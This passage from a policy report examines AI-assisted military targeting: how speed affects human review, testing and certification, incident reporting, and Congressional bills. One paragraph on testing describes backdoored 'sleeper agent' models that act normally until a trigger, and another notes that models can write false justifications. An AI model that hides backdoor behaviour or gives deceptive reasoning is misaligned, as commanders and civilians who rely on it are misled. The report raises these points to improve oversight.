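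The best reply to Stewart and Hinds is that software can give people more time to be patient by speeding up the dull work. They think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time at every stage, including the assessments that inform the final decision. The reply also depends on what commanders do with the hours they save. If software cuts the preparation of a target from six hours to one, the staff can spend the other five watching the site or preparing five more targets. In Iran, US forces seem to have used at least some of the time saved to carry out more strikes.

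### When a judgement becomes a number

The legal objection to speed is that it leads people to treat proportionality as arithmetic. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) raises this concern about decision-support systems. No formula can replace the commander's judgement, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage in circumstances that may have no close precedent.

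One of the numbers armed forces use to manage strike decisions is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval at a higher level. If the cut-off is five, the local commander decides on a strike that would probably kill four civilians, whether the target is a missile about to fire on a city or an empty lorry. The strike on the lorry would not need higher approval, even though killing four people to destroy it would almost certainly be excessive.

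Staff under time pressure can quickly check whether an estimate of four civilian deaths falls within a cut-off of five. Judging whether four deaths would be excessive takes longer, and the conclusion is harder to justify on a form. The faster targets arrive, the more tempting it becomes to treat the cut-off as the legal test. Dorsey sees this as part of an older trend towards quantifying war, which AI extends through its speed and scale.

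Dorsey's argument is legal and conceptual, and she does not measure how judgements change as time runs out. She also acknowledges that such tools can help to protect civilians. An estimate of four deaths gives a lawyer something definite to challenge, unlike a commander's unspoken impression. The danger is greatest when staff have time to read the number but not to ask where it came from. A headquarters that keeps a cut-off could require one written sentence on the military advantage of each strike, including strikes below the cut-off. Reviewers could then see when staff had begun reusing the same sentence.

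### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Five witnesses discussed military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Their central concern was that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

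Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, had said at a Council on Foreign Relations event, published as *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, that the new feature of the Iran war was scale, particularly in targeting with Maven. The moderator noted Admiral Brad Cooper's position that humans make the final decisions on strikes. Cooper leads Central Command.

Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, because a human can make every final decision and still have too little time or information to make it well. None of the five people on the panel represented the Pentagon or a technology company, so none could give the actual review times. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Legislators could usefully ask for the range of review times, including the shortest tenth,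 instead of asking again whether a human was involved.

Some critics have concluded that no review can keep up. In June more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps that lead to a strike. They argued that a "human in the loop" risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Their argument is reasonable where targets outnumber reviewers. It is weaker against using the same software at a pace reviewers can manage, though the groups might answer that no force will accept that pace once it has the software.

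### Who sets the pace

The enemy often dictates how quickly commanders must decide. Missile defence leaves almost no time, so an arrangement to telephone Anthropic during an attack would have been useless. Troops under fire can't wait for a meeting, and a launcher that has just appeared may soon be gone.

The attacker usually chooses when a campaign starts and sets much of the first day's pace. It may have good reasons to hit many targets at once. If an air force destroys half of the enemy's radars on Monday, the crews of the other half will move or prepare to shoot by Tuesday, and more pilots may die. The need for speed applies much more to radars and launchers than to warehouses or office buildings, which will still be there after someone has checked a recent picture of them.

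A commander could rank targets by how soon the opportunity to strike will pass, as well as by their value. Targets that can wait would go to the back of the queue and get a full review. For each urgent target, an officer would record what would happen if the strike came an hour later. Losing a launcher would be a reason to hurry, but missing the day's quota would not, because the commander set that deadline and can move it.

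Claims of urgency need checking too. In Kabul, the belief that an attack was imminent came from the same misreading of the car that made it look like a target. Anyone who doubted the identification also had reason to doubt the deadline, but people are less likely to raise doubts under a deadline.

### Tools that produce options in seconds

AI agents may soon shorten the process again. Given a single request, an agent might search intelligence reports, choose a target, pair it with an aircraft and write up the result. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

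When people did these steps separately, somebody could notice a mistake at each handover. Stewart and Hinds warn that errors compound when one algorithm's output feeds the next. If an agent performs four steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all four will be right only about 81 per cent of the time. The commander sees a single option and cannot easily tell which step failed.

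The same tool could help a commander be more careful. An officer worried about a weapon's blast radius could ask for alternatives with a smaller one and get them before the opportunity passes. The officer would then have some of the extra options that Stewart and Hinds associate with more time. For this to work, the agent has to keep each intermediate result, with its sources and their dates, so that an analyst can check any step that looks wrong. Headquarters staff also have to avoid treating every option as a task. A tool that writes an option every five seconds could produce more than 17,000 in a day, and reviewing each one for ten minutes would occupy 120 teams around the clock.

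### Matching consultation to the time available

Different channels suit different deadlines. A conversation that is impossible during a strike may have been easy three months earlier.

| Time available | Typical question | Who can take part | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | Where may a unit use this detector? | Developer, integrator, adviser, lawyer, commander | Limits agreed in advance |
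| Hours | Why are analysts rejecting so many flags tonight? | Adviser and lawyer on shift, perhaps a company engineer | Triggers for a pause |
| Seconds | Should we fire at an incoming missile? | The operator | Settings and orders made earlier |
| After the strike | Should we keep using the system this way? | All of these people, with investigators | A quick review of a sample |

Model developers can have much influence only when consultation can take months, which is also when people can argue without endangering anyone. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the speed and scale of AI-supported operations should stay within human cognitive capacities. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgement. The group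 complains that the Pentagon's existing phrase about human judgement is undefined, but "enough time" would also need a definition.

A headquarters could link the number of targets it accepts for review to the number of reviewers. Four teams working around the clock on ten-minute reviews can handle at most 576 targets a day, and fewer to leave any slack. When more arrive, the commander can add teams or let the less urgent targets wait. Cutting reviews to five minutes should require the commander's written approval, so that it can't happen just because a shift is busy.

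However, the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models is shortening those months. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste at this stage is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. A month may be enough to repeat old tests on a new version, but it is probably too short to discover a new kind of failure, explain it to several commands and change their orders.

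With hours available, an adviser on shift can compare tonight's results with last week's, ask for newer images or call the integrator. It is harder to decide that the problem is serious enough to interrupt the work, and a trigger agreed beforehand makes that easier. On the invented border road, analysts who check carefully reject about 31 per cent of the detector's flags, compared with about 68 per cent in the market town. If the staff agrees to pause whenever analysts reject more than half of a batch of 30 flags, a single batch would set off the trigger about 97 per cent of the time in the town and less than 1 per cent of the time on the road.

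The pause need only affect that detector, so analysts could keep working from other sources. The shift leader should be able to order it without waking the commander. The count alone is enough to justify the pause, so nobody has to accuse the software or the company's engineer. But a hurried analyst who accepts every flag will never trigger the pause, so the staff would need to slip a few known false flags into the queue to check that people are still looking.

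When a decision must be made in seconds, the operator has no time for useful consultation. The operator can follow only the orders and settings that others have already chosen, so those people must decide in advance what happens when the operator is in doubt. The sensible default may be to fire when the target is a missile heading for a city, but it should be to wait when the target is a building, so a single rule for the whole system would be wrong in one of these cases. Crews should also practise switching between the two defaults, since a crew that has spent all night on missile defence may bring the same habits to its next task.

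Reviewing a strike helps with later targeting decisions if the review comes soon enough. The Pentagon sent Congress its civilian casualty report for 2025 on 10 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), which disputes the report's claim of a strong legal record. An annual report can inform legislators, but it is likely to come too late to guide targeting during a campaign as short as the 38-day Iran campaign.

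A headquarters could instead have a separate team re-examine a random sample of each day's targets the next morning. If ten of 1,000 targets came from outdated files, a sample of 200 would have about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. At ten minutes per target, the work would take about 33 team-hours. The review would come too late for anyone killed on the first day, but if the team found an outdated file, the staff might check the others from the same source before the next strikes.

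## Testing before use and reporting after it

A headquarters that finds an outdated target file in its morning review can correct the file itself, but it has to report a mistake in the model to the people who test and build it. Units exchange information with these people both before and after using a system. Beforehand, evaluators test the system and tell commanders when they can rely on it. Afterwards, operators report errors and near misses (mistakes that somebody caught in time) to evaluators and developers.

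### From a test result to a condition of use

An evaluator starts with the intended use, which determines how many errors a commander can accept. The evaluator then collects scenes like those the unit will meet, has people identify what each one shows, and runs the system on them. The results, broken down by terrain, weather and sensor, become a short order. It might allow a unit to use version 4 of a detector by day, over open country, with one type of camera. In any other conditions, the unit needs a second source, and the permission ends when the version changes.

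Each line of that order requires many test scenes. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. So 300 tests without a mistake support a claim of fewer than one error in 100, and about 3,000 are needed to claim fewer than one in 1,000. Supporting the stricter claim separately for four kinds of terrain would take about 12,000 scenes. At five minutes per scene, people would spend about 1,000 hours establishing what the scenes show. Evaluators can reuse the scenes to test later versions, as long as no developer trains a model on them.

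The Pentagon usually rates new technology on a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose adding five criteria, each with a minimum standard: alignment with commanders' intent, confidence justified by test evidence, governance, data, and user readiness. These criteria would help a programme office decide whether to field a system, but a commander who knew only that a detector had met all five would still not know whether it works in particular conditions, such as snow.

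Kane and Chaudhry report that in the most recent public test of Maven, conducted by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, the software identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are a limited guide to how well a unit using Maven would perform now. The software may have improved a great deal since then, and the test compared it with analysts, although a unit uses both together. Analysts using Maven could score above 84 per cent if it finds objects they miss, or below that if they defer to it. Only a test of analysts working with the software would show which happens.

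Even after long testing, crews may not know when to doubt a system. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, running in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Patriot had been tested for decades, but a Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the output once the system's assumptions no longer held.

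### What evaluators cannot see

In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites two answers that explain why testing is hard. The Marine Corps said the Pentagon's tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

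Military and company secrecy both hamper evaluators. The military can't easily bring its checking tools to the secret data, and the company won't let evaluators inspect its model. An evaluator can still measure a model's errors without seeing inside it, but has to guess where to look for them. If the developer disclosed that the training images included almost no snow, for example, the evaluator would test the model on snowy images first.

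Even a well-designed test could miss some faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about "sleeper agents", models tampered with to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, and it can persist through standard safety measures. Passing a test is therefore evidence of how a model behaves under the conditions tested, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a trigger that an enemy has chosen to fall outside those conditions.

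### The rules as they stand

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy set a 30-day target for new models, and Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange regular deliveries with vendors to meet it. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The same memo created the Barrier Removal Board. It meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The board can therefore waive the Pentagon's own test rules but not section 1533. The public strategy does not require the board to tell units which tests it has waived, though a commander would want to know that before relying on the software.

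President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, makes "assurance" one of four aims. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable and controllable. The Pentagon, through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence must submit standard testing methods within 120 days. The memorandum also calls for a plan for a national AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deployment within a month, but the White House's public text contains no such figure and requires only access to the best models "without delay".

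In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), Congress required a team drawn from across the Pentagon to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and levels of scrutiny that depend on the risk of each use. The Pentagon must then apply the framework to every "major" system. A major system is one that is deployed, has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon work, and affects an important information system, so Maven almost certainly qualifies.

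| Source of the rule | Requirement | Deadline | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January strategy | Latest models in use | 30 days after each public release | Uneven |
| January strategy | Barrier Removal Board | None given | In place |
| June memorandum | Standard testing methods | 3 October 2026 | White House officials review them before any publication |
| Section 1533 | Assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Not set up by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
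| Section 1533 | Lead organisations for different uses | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Section 1533 | Assessment of every major system | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

Even if the Pentagon meets every deadline, the framework will arrive about 17 months after the strategy that told officials to hurry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to pay for more testing of targeting systems in the meantime.

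The Pentagon has also found speed hard to achieve. In January Hegseth said that Grok would go live on the department's AI portal that month, according to a Pentagon article carried by MilitarySpot. It arrived with ChatGPT on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The delay shows that an order to move quickly doesn't remove the contract and security work needed to bring in a new supplier. Updating an existing model may not require that work, so the delay isn't a direct test of the 30-day target.

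### Who is responsible for assurance

Formal responsibility lies with the Chief Digital and AI Office, now called the Super Intelligence Office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the office writes and oversees guidance on responsible AI, while the services and agencies carry it out. One of the office's divisions is assigned to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

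That division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that brings together the department's responsible AI staff did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four organisations said the council could have helped with problems they had during that gap. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

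The work has begun but is patchy. By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, across the ten uses GAO examined, seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment and three did not know whether there would be any. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Ten cases can't represent the 378 the department had counted by February, but a person who answers for a system and doesn't know whether anyone will monitor it is probably not receiving error reports.

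A second body, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, a cut that Kane and Chaudhry put at roughly half its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified work harder.

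The office has the least oversight of the programmes the Pentagon buys fastest. In February its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

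Section 1533 does not name the test office as a member of the new team, though the secretary may add it. The Chief Digital and AI Officer heads the team, and that officer's office must also report monthly on how quickly it is deploying its priority projects. This gives the officer a reason to find that a model is ready. The arrangement would be more credible if the team included a representative from the test office who could attach a dissent to any assessment.

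### The case for faster fielding

Slow testing can also do harm. An analyst who waits two years for a better detector works with a worse one in the meantime, and part of the harm falls on the people it mislabels. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's old approach kept soldiers away from development and often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. He argued that Maven succeeded because engineers worked beside its users, and he credited it with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

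Hegseth's strategy also argues for learning through use, by putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback "within days not years". No laboratory can reproduce a real headquarters, so early use may reveal faults that another six months of testing would miss. This is a good reason to field a planning tool or a search function early, because users can see when it fails. The argument is weaker for target labels, because an error may be discovered only after a strike, if ever.

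Stanley told the subcommittee that the question "is not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled". His statement gives the number of targets struck and the time saved, which show that staff used Maven heavily and quickly, but it gives no error rate. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme can supply the number of identifications Maven got right.

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, and they want faster security approvals. Those approvals can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the approved version of a model may be obsolete. But Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the means to check the AI it now lets through. It relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks because it lacks the engineers, computing power and usable data to run its own, and a board that waives requirements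 can't supply them.

Kane and Chaudhry also distinguish two checks that are both called "testing". A security review checks whether software endangers the network that hosts it, and continuous monitoring can remove some of the delay from that review. A capability evaluation tests whether the software does what its vendor claims, and they would keep it however fast the security review becomes. This seems right, and it answers much of the argument for speed, since most of the delay they describe comes from security paperwork.

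*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI laboratories have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, and so lowered the standard for military use. On that view, more evaluators would help only if the Pentagon also set the standard that systems must meet.

### Legal review under Article 36

Legal reviews of new weapons give lawyers a separate occasion to question developers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that the duty probably binds every state as customary law, though other lawyers disagree.

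Whether the duty covers decision support depends on the words "means or method". A government can argue that target-ranking software applies no force, and that if it needs a weapons review, so do maps and spreadsheets. Opponents can reply that a "method" includes the way a force fights, and that a staff that strikes from a machine-ranked list is fighting in a new way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make such reviews mandatory.

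Winning that argument might change less than either side expects. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, another system Israel used in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal review, because the problem was mainly how the army used them. A single review can also become outdated, since a model may change after deployment or its users may find new purposes for it. Operators experimenting with Maven, for example, turned it from a video tool into a targeting system. Assaad and Dorsey would treat such a change as grounds for a new review.

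A government could choose which software to review based on what it does, including software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm but not software that schedules lorries. The review would be most useful to a commander if it listed the uses the lawyers had examined. A targeting officer could then see that nobody had approved a summarising tool for choosing between buildings.

### How a report gets back

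Suppose an analyst sees that a detector has labelled an ambulance as a missile carrier, and rejects the label. This near miss can lead to improvements only if the analyst reports it and someone keeps the image and the version number. A person with the right clearance must then pass the case to the integrator, which must work out whether the fault is in the model, the data or a setting. If the fault is in the model, the developer changes it. Evaluators then test the change and revise the conditions of use, and other units need to hear about the change and the revised conditions.

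The analyst may decide not to report a problem at all. Reporting takes time, and describing a label that the analyst nearly accepted can look like admitting fault. The risk to the analyst is much greater after a harmful strike, because a report could become evidence in an investigation. Civil aviation in the United States has a partial solution. Pilots send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. A military scheme could protect reports of near misses in the same way without protecting anyone who ordered an unlawful attack.

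Some of the losses occur because a fault is rare. If a fault affects one output in 10,000 and a unit handles 500 outputs a day, the unit will see the fault about every 20 days. If analysts report one case in ten, the unit will file one report about every 200 days, by which time the Pentagon may have replaced the model more than once. Twenty units that pool their reports would produce one about every ten days, soon enough for somebody to notice a pattern.

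A central place to collect reports is therefore more valuable than twenty careful units, but the public rules don't clearly provide one. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but none of its orders uses the term. It does require a new policy on AI in national security systems with "reporting requirements", which could fill the gap if they cover errors as well as paperwork. Buying offices have a similar weakness. GAO found that the Pentagon was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it to. Intelligence agencies have a clearer duty. According to Lawfare, section 6602 of the same defence act requires each of them to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness" and other qualities of its AI systems.

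Security classification stops many written reports from reaching the developer. The image of the ambulance may reveal a drone's position or the quality of its camera, but a developer seldom needs the image. "White van with a roof rack, seen from a steep angle at dusk, labelled as a launcher by version 4" gives an engineer enough to look for similar pictures in open sources. An integrator that learns of the fault may also withhold it from the government for commercial reasons, because it does not want a competitor or the next buyer to hear of it. A contract could require the company to report every confirmed fault to the government within a fixed number of days, and let the government warn other units.

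### Civilian-harm investigators

Analysts can report only the errors they notice. When the detector, the analyst and the commander all make the same mistake, only someone who finds out after the strike who was in the building can correct it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to place specialists in civilian harm at its commands, and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past cases. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders planned to close the centre and the policy office that worked with it. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon could weaken it more easily than abolish it.

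Investigators' findings matter to developers because they can correct a detector's training data. When an analyst rejects a flag, the developer can gain an example of a mistake. But a flag that everyone wrongly accepted is recorded as a success, and a later model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake. If an investigator establishes that the "launcher" was a water tanker, the developer can relabel the flag as an error.

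The investigator also has to identify the kind of error, because the remedy depends on it. Better training images, for example, would not have corrected an outdated file, which officials have reportedly given as one explanation for the strike in Minab. To tell such causes apart, investigators need to know what the staff saw on the screen at the time, and few will find out unless the software kept a record.

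### Logs, reports and retests

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs that make a system's output auditable, including any reasoning a language model writes out. That reasoning is worth keeping, but investigators should treat it with care because models can produce false justifications. The system's version, the sources and their dates, the confidence score, and what the user did next are more dependable evidence. These logs would be easy to store. At ten megabytes per target, excluding video, records of all 13,000 strikes in the Iran campaign would take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

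CSET's proposed central repository of failures needs someone to send reports and someone to receive them. Browne and Bailey would not consider a system ready until operators have a channel for reporting problems and the programme has a plan for monitoring the system. A unit could test that channel before an operation by sending a false report and timing the reply. If nobody replies within a week, the commander can expect little help from the channel during a 38-day campaign.

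Several groups want the Pentagon to run its own tests throughout a model's life. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes benchmarking that continues after purchase, measures of how people and AI perform together, and a shared repository. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at places such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already does classified work. Evaluators would compare each new version of a model with human analysts, try to trick it, and measure how closely operators check its output at wartime speed.

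Retesting every new version from scratch would be hard to fit into 30 days, but comparing it with the previous version takes much less work. Suppose two versions of a detector sort the same 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong, including 30 that the old version also got wrong. The new version has therefore corrected 70 mistakes and made 50 new ones. The two versions disagree on only those 120 vehicles, so people who check just those will find every new mistake.

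Analysts most need to see the 50 new mistakes, because what they learned from the old version won't help them anticipate these. The 30 mistakes that both versions make will stay hidden without a test on the full set of scenes whose contents people have already confirmed. If the new mistakes mostly involve ambulances, the commander could keep using the old version for targeting until the developer fixes the new one. The contract would have to allow this, and the 30-day target would have to allow exceptions.

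## Standing forums, legislators and international bodies

A commander who wants to keep an older version of a detector can't change a Pentagon-wide deadline, and neither can the company that built the detector. Rules that broad come from senior officials, Congress and, much less directly, agreements between states.

### The working group of companies and officials

On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the companies that train the most advanced models, cloud providers, and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an "important forum for ongoing dialogue" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

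The announcement names no companies, sets no date for a first meeting and gives the group no power to decide anything. It describes a plan to convene the group, which doesn't show that the group has met. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the next day, so the developer with the most experience on classified networks may well not be included. Integrators such as Palantir, which neither trains the leading models nor is mainly a cloud provider, may be missing too. Yet in Maven, Palantir is one of the few parties that can pass a developer's warning to an analyst.

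A group that only talks could still be useful. Operational staff could tell every developer at once how long their planning sessions last, which matters because the models in Drinkall's simulated crises accepted more harm as the sessions went on. Companies will be reluctant to describe their models' mistakes in front of competitors, so a Pentagon official could collect the faults from each company privately and circulate them by type, without naming the companies.

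The word "dialogue" may also have legal consequences. When a US agency sets up a group to get collective advice from members who include people outside the federal government, federal law generally requires a public charter and a balanced membership. A group that only exchanges information can usually avoid both requirements. Such a group is easier to run, but people outside it have little chance of learning what the companies asked for.

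Congress has created a more formal body inside the Pentagon, the AI Futures Steering Committee. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. It only has to meet once every three months, has no staff or budget of its own, and owes Congress a report by 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting it up. The companies have no seats on the committee, so it can decide policy without hearing from them, and their own working group has no power to make decisions.

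### What legislators can add

If OpenAI insists on a limit, the Pentagon can buy from a rival that doesn't. A statute with the same limit binds the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model. It also outranks a presidential memorandum, and legislators, unlike a company's executives, have a mandate from voters.

Congress can also demand information that a company could only request. Basumallik and colleagues trace how it has done this with the directive on autonomy in weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, the fiscal 2025 act required annual reports on autonomous weapons until 2029, and the fiscal 2026 act required written notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's rules. These requirements cover weapons, however, so they don't apply to a platform like Maven.

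Officials sometimes miss deadlines that Congress sets, as they did with the assessment team under section 1533. Legislators can respond by withholding something officials want. For example, the Senate's version of the new defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

### Senator Kelly's amendment

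Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced a bill on human control of military AI on 4 June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of it into its draft of the annual defence bill the following week. The committee's text mostly follows a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee approved the whole draft by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran.

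The central term in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), as Kelly introduced it, is "ultimate human responsibility". It means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency" in three ways:

- understand the setting in which the weapon system operates, through training and through design and testing that support oversight
- supervise, intervene in or stop its use of force
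- ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement

The amendment's duty to allow supervision and intervention applies only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design rules apply only as far as practicable. A designer could therefore argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a particular weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would block the removal of people from the steps leading to a strike, but its wording is looser than that.

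It is also arguable whether the bill applies to decision support. Its design rules cover any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon operates, which seems to include Maven's detectors. But it defines ultimate human responsibility "with respect to a weapon system", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that software for ranking targets isn't a weapon system. The strictest rule clearly excludes such software. Only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision would need a certificate from the Pentagon's independent test office, and a retest after any significant update.

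Several smaller provisions would do more for a targeting cell. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the operator's actions, in enough detail for someone to review a strike afterwards. With such records, the Pentagon could probably have established whether AI contributed to the 2024 strikes in Iraq that it could not explain. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability or its screens "without fear of reprisal". Commanders and operators would retrain when the software changed, and would have to show regularly that they can still identify targets by hand, a skill a unit needs if it is going to switch a detector off.

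The bill would also create a central repository for failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Taken literally, this requirement could overwhelm the repository. The detector in the invented market town wrongly flags 95 civilian vehicles in every 1,000, and a unit that had to report each one separately would soon stop reporting. A daily count would be enough for routine errors, and units could write full reports only for sudden changes and for mistakes that nearly led to a strike.

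Under Kelly's bill, the repository's findings would go "across the Department of Defense", and members of Congress would get a classified briefing twice a year. The bill does not require the Pentagon to share the findings with the company that built the system, though the Pentagon could still do so.

Liang confirms that the committee's text includes the record-keeping rule and a repository that tracks near misses. The text also gives the test office the job of checking that systems work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

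### The House's draft and the question of scope

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026, would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. It names planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommending attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the Pentagon had relied heavily on decision support to plan strikes in Iran and would now need some governance for those systems too. He considered the issues difficult because a conventional planning staff has many kinds of expert who check one another, while it is almost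 impossible to see how AI software reached its answer.

The section would require the defence secretary to issue rules on approval, testing, human involvement, audit and periodic review within a year of the bill becoming law, but it leaves nearly all of their content to the Pentagon. Congress would then receive reports twice a year, until the end of 2032, on which uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. These reports would be valuable because no public list shows which uses of a targeting platform have been refused.

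The same draft would write into law the 30-day target for new models on AI platforms shared across the department. It would require those models to comply with existing test rules, but it has no procedure for a headquarters that wants to keep an older version. A commander could have a legal right to a careful policy on targeting software and still receive a new model every month.

Two Senate bills from June drew the boundary elsewhere. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), from Adam Schiff, would name accountable individuals for weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. It might not cover a platform that only sends recommendations to a person, because its definition starts from a weapon system. The Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) sorts autonomous weapons by the consequences of failure, with one level for little or no risk to human life and another for moderate to high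 risk. That test would suit decision support better than any definition of a weapon, because it would separate a tool that schedules lorries from one that proposes buildings to bomb, even though neither fires anything.

### What advocates asked for and what they got

On 3 June, Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other advocacy groups sent the leaders of both armed services committees a letter asking for human approval of every target. The groups wanted the requirement in law because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote. The table compares their requests with the drafts of May and June.

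| Request | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves every target | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with a way to intervene | The Pentagon writes rules on human involvement |
| Enough time and information | Monitoring data for the people in control | Training and testing in proportion to the risk |
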